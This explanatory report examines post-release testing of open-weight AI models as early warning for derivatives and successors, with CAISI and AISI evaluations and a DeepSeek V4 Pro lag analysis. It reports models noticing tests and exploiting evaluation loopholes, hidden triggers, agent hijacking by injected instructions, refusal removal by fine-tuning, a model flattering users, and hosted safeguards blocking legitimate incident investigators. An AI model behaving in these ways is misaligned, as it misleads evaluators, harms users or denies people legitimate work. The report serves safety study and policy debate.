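# Post-release evaluation of open-weight AI models as early warning for later releases

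## Open-weight models, their later versions, and the idea of early warning

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's machines, and the public can use it only through an interface the developer controls. Governments and independent researchers test both kinds, often after release. Post-release evaluation of a closed model is useful because a developer who learns of a fault can change the model or take it down. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, so testing one after release needs another justification. The main candidate is early warning, the idea that what testers learn about one model might help people prepare for modified copies of it and for the models that come next. Critics argue that the testing comes too late to matter.

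Two government bodies publish much of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its tasks include evaluating American and foreign models for dangerous abilities and backdoors, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By NIST's account, the centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It had taken the name CAISSI by November 2026, but most of its work on open-weight models came out under the CAISI name. The UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Cabinet Office according to its *AI Security Institute* page. AISI tests leading systems before and after launch and studies how far they could help with misuse, how well their safeguards hold and how reliably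 they behave as intended.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are numbers that hold what it learned in training. They set how the model prioritises different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Most open-weight releases aren't "open source" in the software sense, because the developer withholds the training data and training code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

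The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, filter requests and answers, patch weaknesses, and withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer loses these controls over anyone who runs a private copy, and AISI calls this loss permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard for a developer to enforce. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited.

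*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it released that model with open weights. People download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the central site for sharing open models. Hugging Face could delete the page, which would put off many casual users, but anyone with a copy could keep it and pass it on. OpenAI could also publish a repaired version, but nobody would have to install it.

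After publication, a model keeps only what the developer trained into its weights. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, but a little fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) often removes the refusals. An attacker doesn't have to collect harmful examples for this, since the model can produce them when prompted, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing developer Z.ai wrote with the organisation Concordia AI. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Knowledge is much harder to remove. Techniques meant to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous subject tend only to hide the knowledge, and researchers have undone some of the best of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

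The stronger defence is to keep the material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, a user can still give the model the missing documents, and developers have to decide on this defence before training starts.

### Derivatives and successors

A finding about a released model might predict something about two kinds of later model, derivatives and successors. A derivative is a modified copy of the released model, which anyone can make by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another model. A successor is a later model from the same developer or of the same class, whether or not it reuses the earlier weights.

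A derivative starts with the same weights that the testers examined, so their findings still apply unless the modification changed the model's behavior in those respects. Testers can check much of this by making the changes that outsiders are likely to make and testing again. Tse and colleagues say that a developer should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by how it performs as released. Derivatives also inherit flaws, so when many applications rest on a few base models, a single weakness appears in all of them, and a fix reaches only the developers who adopt it.

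No such experiment is possible for a successor, because its weights don't exist yet or the testers can't access them. Any inference has to rely on causes that the two models share, such as the training data, the training method or the company's care over safety. If these stay the same, similar results are likely, but the developer can change any of them without telling anyone. If the successor comes from another company, the general pace of the field is often the only basis left for the inference. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a delay usually called the lag. It cautioned that this result did not predict whether future open-weight models would match the much larger jumps in ability that two closed models had made in April.

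Some successors reuse earlier weights. In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it built on the same base model as GLM-5.2 from two months before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). A base model is the product of the first, longest stage of training, which later stages shape into a usable assistant. The shared base is a reason to expect a finding about GLM-5.2 to hold for GLM-5.3 only if the finding traces to the base model rather than to later training. Outside testers will often be unable to tell which stage a finding traces to.

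### Abilities, safeguards and unwanted behaviour

How well a finding carries over to later models also depends on the kind of test that produced it. A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries hard to bring out its abilities. A safeguard test measures how well the model's refusals, and any filters around it, withstand attempts to get harmful help. Tests for unwanted behaviour check for things that neither the user nor (usually) the developer asked for, such as deceiving people or acting on a hidden trigger. A single evaluation can combine these kinds of test. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older, and separately called its performance on safeguards and security mixed.

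Findings that a model has a capability should apply to later versions more reliably than findings that it lacks one. If a model can already write working attack code, its derivatives probably can too, although heavy compression may weaken the ability. Developers generally try to make successors more capable, so the finding also serves as a lower bound for them, but it does not show how much more capable the next model will be. A model's failure at a task is weak evidence of how a derivative trained specifically for that task will perform, and even weaker evidence of how a successor will.

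A finding that a released model's safeguards are weak applies to its copies more reliably than a finding that they are strong. Most people who copy a model with weak refusals have no reason to strengthen them, whereas a finding of strong refusals holds only for copies that nobody has tampered with. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The summary from NIST (2026) adds that the tests covered only prompts, and that anyone who hosts such a model can circumvent its safeguards regardless. A successor's result depends on what the developer did in the meantime, and one new round of safety training can change it either way. Knowledge of *how* the safeguards failed may stay useful for longer than the score. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight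 models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and if weaknesses do carry over, testers can use them to find those weaknesses too.

Unwanted behaviour is the hardest to project to later versions. Fine-tuning may preserve it, erase it or add to it, and Özcan and colleagues point out that small, harmless-looking changes can make a model misbehave in ways that standard evaluations often miss. Whether the behaviour returns in a successor depends on whether its cause in training is still there, which outsiders rarely know. As with safeguards, the developer may also read the finding and remove the cause, in which case the prediction looks wrong because the developer acted on the warning. A mismatch between a finding and the next model is therefore not enough to show that the test was useless, since that depends on why they differ.

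### When a finding is an early warning

A finding about a released model is an early warning if it meets four conditions: the test detects something real, the finding carries over to a later model, it is available before that model is released, and someone who receives it can act on it. Even a good test can fail to meet any one of these conditions.

An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability if testers don't try hard enough to draw it out. AISI thought its own set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to raise their performance. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which may also let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

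Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, and NIST published the summary on 17 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights later. That left only four weeks between the published finding and the announcement of the successor. A finding must also be published if it is to warn anyone outside the government. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This seems too sweeping, because NIST's listing includes an item on GLM-5.3 and a new draft guide on evaluation, open for comment until February 2027. Still, further results depend on a small office with $10 million a year and no permanent leader.

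How a finding can be used depends on who acts on it. The developer can change how it trains or releases the next model, and Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring after release for this purpose. The owners of vulnerable computer systems can repair them. AISI describes preparation time as the period in which defenders can act before an ability already seen in closed models appears in an open-weight one. These defenders don't need the developer's cooperation, which is useful when the developer is abroad or unresponsive.

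The options disappear one by one, as in this invented example. A company publishes the weights of Model A in March. Testers find that Model A can break into a common type of office server, and that a few hours of fine-tuning removes its refusals. Someone then uploads a copy without the refusals, and the company publishes Model B in July.

| Date | Event | Choices now closed | Choices still open |
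|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Company publishes the weights of Model A | Withholding A, or giving it to selected users first | Whether others host, adopt or test A |
| 6 April | Testers publish their finding | None that the release had not already closed | Server owners can repair their systems; hosting sites can look out for stripped copies; the company can retrain, delay or withhold B |
| 20 April | A derivative without refusals appears | Keeping such a copy out of circulation | Sites can remove it from view; server owners can still make repairs, with less time in hand; all choices about B that were open on 6 April |
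| 13 July | Company publishes the weights of Model B | Withholding B, or giving it to selected users first | Defences against B; the design and release of Model C |

The finding of 6 April comes too late for Model A, but it precedes the derivative by two weeks and Model B by fourteen. Fourteen weeks gives the company less room to change Model B than it seems, because the company settled the main training data when that training began, which may well have been before April. GLM-5.3's base model, for example, already existed when CAISI tested GLM-5.2. A company can usually still change the later training and the manner of release at short notice. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 at first, citing the risk of misuse, and let vetted security partners evaluate the model before it published them. A company could also argue that Model B adds little danger because Model A is already publicly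 available. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

If the testers had published on 20 July instead, their finding would have come too late to warn people about the first derivative or Model B. It could still have warned them about Model C and about further derivatives of Model A, which can keep appearing as long as anyone has a copy of that model.

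## The case for and against testing a model that cannot be recalled

Few writers directly address the value of post-release testing. Most argue about related questions, such as what a developer owes the public before release or whether governments should restrict open weights at all, and their answers imply a view on testing. There are four competing views, and the writers closest to each mostly don't endorse it in full.

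### Nothing the testers find can undo the release

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that everything a developer does before publishing weights matters more because nobody can recall them afterwards. Zhang wants developers of open-weight models to describe the attackers they have in mind before running any tests, including their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money, and how long they can persist. The paper is about pre-release work. Inferring from it that later testing comes too late also requires assuming that a finding prevents little harm if it can't change the model it concerns, and that the same effort would have prevented more harm before release.

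With a closed model, a government can still act after release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The same order could not have switched off weights that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) recounts the shutdown in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and thinks export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

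The trouble with this view is that it relies on pre-release tests working well. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Krueger did not expect any amount of investment to fix this soon. In the same month Anthropic admitted that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. If the best-funded developers are left with doubts of that size at launch, later testers have plenty still to find. (Krueger's point applies to them too, of course. A clean result in July is no more reassuring than a clean result in May.)

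The premise about effort seems even weaker. It depends on testers being able to choose when to test. Those who first see a model on its download page, as a government institute might, can test earlier only if the developer gives them access before release or a government requires it to.

### Who gets to see results before release

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The firm found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine, or 1.1%, had such results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

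Someone outside these companies who wanted to know on launch day how a new model had done in safety tests would nearly always have found nothing. This doesn't show that the companies ran no tests, since they could have tested privately. It also doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than others, because the article gives no matching figure for American ones. With an average of about 95 releases per company, many of the 857 must have been minor versions, for which a separate safety result would be unusual anywhere. Some results also reach the public by another route. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, invited companies in 2026 to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

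Government rules do little to fill this gap. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but according to Özcan and colleagues they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and user rights, and less with tests for unexpected behaviour. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, finalised in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it should adopt core technical safety measures before release, whether or not they publish the weights. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the drafters emphasised safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model.

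Özcan and colleagues mention reports that the French open-weight developer Mistral had committed to the Code, and say other open-weight developers' response is uncertain. A company that doesn't commit to the Code still has duties under the Act if it offers its model in the EU. But it is hard to see how the Code or the Act would affect a developer abroad that uploads weights and does no business in Europe, or a private user who removes a model's refusals at home. Warning people who build on a model helps only those who want to be careful.

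The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. The underlying order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks AI companies to share powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

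The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three anonymous people familiar with the policy, and nobody can check their account while the text stays secret. If they are right, the government does not ask for early access to either Chinese or American open-weight models. One possible reason is that open-weight models were less capable than the best American closed models at the time, but this may not remain true for long. If AISI's lag of four to seven months on cyberattack tasks held, an ability that officials examined in a closed model in August would appear between December and March in an open-weight model for which the government had not requested early access.

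### What one release may show about the next

When a company gives outsiders no early access, a test after release is their first chance to learn what it can build. According to the forecasting argument, the result is also evidence about what will come next. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, made the fullest case for using evidence in this way in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It prepared the report under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

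NTIA (2024) considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended actively monitoring for risks without restricting the systems then available. It judged the evidence on marginal risk too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban would have prevented further evidence from being gathered.

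The *Recommendations* chapter of NTIA's report proposes that the government do this monitoring by collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds fixed in advance, and acting when an indicator crosses its threshold. Each risk would have at least one leading indicator, with a threshold and a list of possible responses. In an invented example, the risk might be attacks on hospitals, and the indicator might be the score of the best open-weight models on a fixed set of break-in tasks. The threshold would be a particular score, and the responses might range from a warning to hospitals to a licensing rule for future releases.

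In NTIA's proposal, the early warning comes mostly from closed models. NTIA called their abilities a good indicator of what open-weight models would later be able to do, and it wanted the government to track the lag between the two, which it called the "policymaking runway". Measuring that lag requires testing open-weight models that are already out. These post-release tests have a specific but modest role, which is to show how far open-weight models have caught up with abilities already seen in closed ones. The agency also gave a reason to test models instead of relying on their size. Meta's Llama 3 8B fell below the size that the executive order used to define models of concern, yet it beat Llama 2 70B, an older model nearly nine times as large, on several benchmarks.

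NTIA presented all this as a way to monitor the whole field. Outsiders may only be able to test a foreign developer's model after its release, but this stronger claim is an inference from the gaps in disclosure and early access.

NTIA itself supplied much of the case against forecasting. It considered models to be changing too fast, and extrapolation from current abilities too difficult, to decide whether open weights did more harm than good. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) also quotes the agency as admitting that marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even if performance could be extrapolated perfectly. For example, an evaluator could correctly predict the next model's score and still not know how many more break-ins to expect.

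One argument against testing open-weight models is that closed models can provide almost all the warning needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of closed models at about six months and expects it to last. If closed models turn out to be aligned with human interests, the essay argues, they will have those six months to warn people of dangerous open-weight models and help them prepare. The essay makes this point about AI takeover and considers human misuse more troubling, but the reasoning could be extended to misuse by treating tests of closed models as sufficient warning. The extension seems sound for general abilities, as long as somebody keeps checking that the lead hasn't shrunk. It doesn't work for safeguards or unwanted behaviour, because testing an American closed model reveals almost nothing about how well a Chinese company has trained its next model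 to refuse.

Only part of the 2024 proposal survives. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. CAISI has taken on the testing that NTIA expected of its predecessor, and both it and AISI have measured the runway by comparing open-weight models with older closed ones. The thresholds and responses are less developed. In June 2026 Zhang found that government bodies had named restrictions on open-weight releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards but had no clear mechanism for escalating to them. NTIA had also wanted the government to define which open-weight models should be tested before release and to publish the results where possible, but the reported exemption in the 2026 framework runs counter to this.

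### Public use as a test in itself

NTIA wrote in 2024 that technical evaluation cannot anticipate the many ways people might use a model once it is released into society, and that the government could draw on the research an open environment produces. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) argues that outside developers, auditors and regulators who have the weights can look for concealed faults, such as a tendency to plant backdoors in code, before anyone builds the model into a product. Brooks formerly led public policy at Stability AI, which maintains the open image model Stable Diffusion. Many people are in a position to notice problems, because open models are widely adapted. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

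A bolder version of the argument counts people who misuse the model among its testers. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer never discovers because nobody at the company gives it a harmful enough instruction. The argument is that someone soon will once the weights are public, and that society will then learn of the danger from a small incident instead of a large one, because the damage is limited to what that model can do. This extends NTIA's remark about unforeseen uses from well-meaning users to criminals, which is further than either NTIA or Brooks goes. It only works if people notice the misuse, trace it to the model, and respond before a more capable model arrives.

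Özcan and colleagues see the same sequence of events as the danger. They warn that without tracking in advance, people may realise that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused, and they do not accept the lack of catastrophes so far as evidence of safety. The strength of the bolder argument depends heavily on the type of harm. Defenders can learn from each of the many small computer intrusions that criminals carry out, but the first visible misuse involving a biological weapon might be the catastrophe.

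Misuse is also hard to trace to a particular model. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a company that was investigating an attack by AI agents. Its staff did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. They first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and were able to analyse the logs with it. The episode suggests that open-weight models can help defenders and that misuse may not reveal which released models are dangerous.

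Deliberate testing can supply much of the information that accidents would, without harming anyone. A team can give a released model the worst instructions it can think of, on an isolated network, and publish what happens. If the public discovers things that developers miss, that seems to me more a reason to fund such teams generously and have them watch what users are doing than to wait for accidents.

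### Testing tied to a decision

A finding may be correct and early and still change nothing if nobody has to act on it. This worry lies behind the tiered release rules that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose. Evaluators would assess the risks of a model at a given level of ability, and the result would determine whether the developer could publish the weights, or which further safeguards it would need first. More capable models would face stricter conditions. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter opinion piece by the same three writers, adds that some weights might one day go only to verified users for approved purposes. The writers object that the decision now rests solely on the developer's judgment. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a standard that loosens as more dangerous models come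 out. The three do not say that testing is useless without a release rule.

Company policies don't yet firmly tie test results to decisions about later releases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

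Test results can also clear a model for release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. Brooks, who wants openness by default, would accept a duty to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document the decision. This puts Brooks closer to the advocates of tiers than their articles' titles suggest. They disagree about what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Brooks would let the release go ahead, while the advocates of tiers want credible evidence of safety first. If Krueger is right about what tests can show, the evidence will usually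 be uncertain, and most releases will depend on how this disagreement is resolved.

Any such rule also applies only in the country that adopts it. NTIA acknowledged that if other countries let developers publish weights freely, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that an American ban would let China dominate the field, since Chinese developers already publish most of the capable open-weight models, and would weaken US credibility in negotiating common standards. Hedlin is arguing against a ban, but a strict enough tier would have the same effect. Hedlin would rather have the government promise to buy or reward American open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety, which would also give test results practical consequences.

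The word "only" is the weakest part of this position, because many decisions don't depend on a release rule. A hospital warned by a finding can use the time to repair its servers, and a bank can choose not to build on a model whose safeguards fail.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of openness, but much of it depends on facts that someone could check.

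Comparing what a developer reported at launch with what outsiders found later shows how much pre-release tests miss. That comparison is rarely possible for Chinese models. SemiAnalysis found only nine releases with a test result at or before launch.

The length of the lag matters to nearly everyone. When GLM-5.2 appeared, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the main disagreement in AI security as how quickly China was catching up, and reported confusion across the industry over how to measure risk. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag of open-weight models at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. This variation may matter more than the average, because a defender who plans for an average lag of six months will be unprepared if the lag for hacking is two months.

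It is also uncertain how often a finding about one release holds for the developer's next one, since a developer can change course, as Moonshot did after Kimi K3. If findings rarely carry over, testing a released model tells forecasters little beyond what they could learn from the general pace of the field.

A published finding helps defenders only if it leads them to repair their systems sooner than they otherwise would have, and attackers can also use it to choose which free model to download. Counting repairs before and after publication would be a first step in measuring whether defenders benefit, though a fall in successful attacks could have many other causes.

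Nobody knows how much a release rule in one country would change what people elsewhere can download. That depends on whether foreign developers would accept the rule to keep access to a large market, and on how soon another developer would publish a model as capable as the one the rule held back.

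## DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro: measuring the lag behind closed models

Between September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published three evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. The first covered DeepSeek V3.1 and two older DeepSeek models, the second covered Kimi K2 Thinking from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the third covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to V3.1. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek estimated three to six months. Comparing the first and third reports can also show whether the earlier results gave any warning of V4 Pro.

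### The reports of 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In its first report, dated 30 September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights locally rather than through its online service. The results therefore apply to the models that anyone can download, without any filters DeepSeek may add on its own servers.

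The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of the 13 performance benchmarks. Its lead was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. One American model matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.

The gap between the DeepSeek and American models was much wider on security. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

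Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December, referring readers to the September report for its methods. CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix, K2 Thinking scored 56.2% and V3.1 54.8%. Both scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles on which gpt-oss scored 49.5% and GPT-5 73.5%. But on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 36.7%. Adoption was low, with a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face a month after release as R1 had at the same age.

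CAISI did not give the lag in months in its September summary or its December report. Readers could see that the Chinese models trailed, but not how long an open-weight model might take to reach GPT-5's level.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its evaluation about a week later, on 1 May. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for configuration errors, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The evaluation used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For tasks that take many steps, the model worked in a simple loop, with the same fixed limit on text as every other model.

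V4 Pro is difficult to compare with models from 2024 or 2025 because they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Evaluators retire benchmarks that have become too easy and add harder ones. Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers, and they usually solve it with item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together from a single table of results. CAISI applied this method to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, treating the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. As CAISI explains in its later assessment of GLM-5.2, older benchmarks such as Cybench stay in the table. They help connect new models with old ones.

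CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. The function σ converts any difference between ability and difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty.

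A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so that a benchmark with hundreds of questions doesn't outweigh the others. V4 Pro attempted only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, so CAISI used the fit to estimate its score on the whole set.

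CAISI reports ability on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players. A 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). GPT-5.5 therefore succeeds about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

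Between 2025 and 2026, the gap on GPQA narrowed in percentage points but widened in odds. GPT-5 led V3.1 by 7.6 points in 2025, and GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 6 points in 2026. GPT-5's odds of answering correctly were 1.7 times V3.1's, while GPT-5.5's were 2.7 times V4 Pro's. When both models are close to full marks, a few points represent a large relative difference in how often they fail.

To convert scores to months, CAISI takes the models that outscored every earlier model from their own country and fits a straight line for each country to their scores by release date. V4 Pro's lag can be read off the chart as the time between the American line reaching 800 and V4 Pro's release. CAISI estimates the lag at about eight months and says V4 Pro most resembles GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025.

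If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight and a half months, or roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error CAISI gives for V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, shifts the estimated lag by about two weeks. The margin covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of benchmarks, so a dispute over whether the lag is two months or eight must be about what CAISI tested and how.

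The two lines also compare countries rather than open and closed models. This makes little difference for V4 Pro, since it has open weights and the best American models are closed. But Chinese companies release closed models too, and a strong one would shorten the national lag without giving people any new weights to download.

### Why DeepSeek's tests gave a shorter lag

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published scores make V4 Pro look about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself claimed less. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trailed the frontier by about three to six months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, says the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek's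 estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, saw no evidence that Chinese companies were catching up, and its *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes DeepSeek's figure as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

CAISI's scores for V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 show where the disagreement comes from.

| Benchmark | Type of task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
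|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
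| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |

On the first six benchmarks, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within five points of it, and those results alone would make a lag of two or three months plausible. On the last three, it was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5.

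CAISI emphasises that two of the last three are held-out tests, whose questions developers should not have seen. It built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps this set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles off the internet, but calls it "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it. A developer can raise its model's score on a public test by training on the questions, deliberately or by accident, or on very similar ones. It can't easily do this with a test it hasn't seen.

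This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for V4 Pro's poor score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose challenges CAISI took from a public training platform. The three tests also leave more room for a stronger model to pull ahead, since GPT-5.5 scored between 71% and 79% on them, compared with at least 96% on the mathematics tests. The hacking and programming tests also require many steps of independent work, and V4 Pro may be worse at that. Separating these explanations would require public and private versions of the same kind of task, at the same difficulty.

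The weighting gave these three tests a large share of V4 Pro's overall score. CAISI tested the model on only one benchmark in abstract reasoning, one in hacking and two in software engineering, including PortBench. If CAISI's equal weighting of domains applied directly to these nine results, the abstract reasoning and hacking tests each made up a fifth of the score and PortBench a tenth, or half in total.

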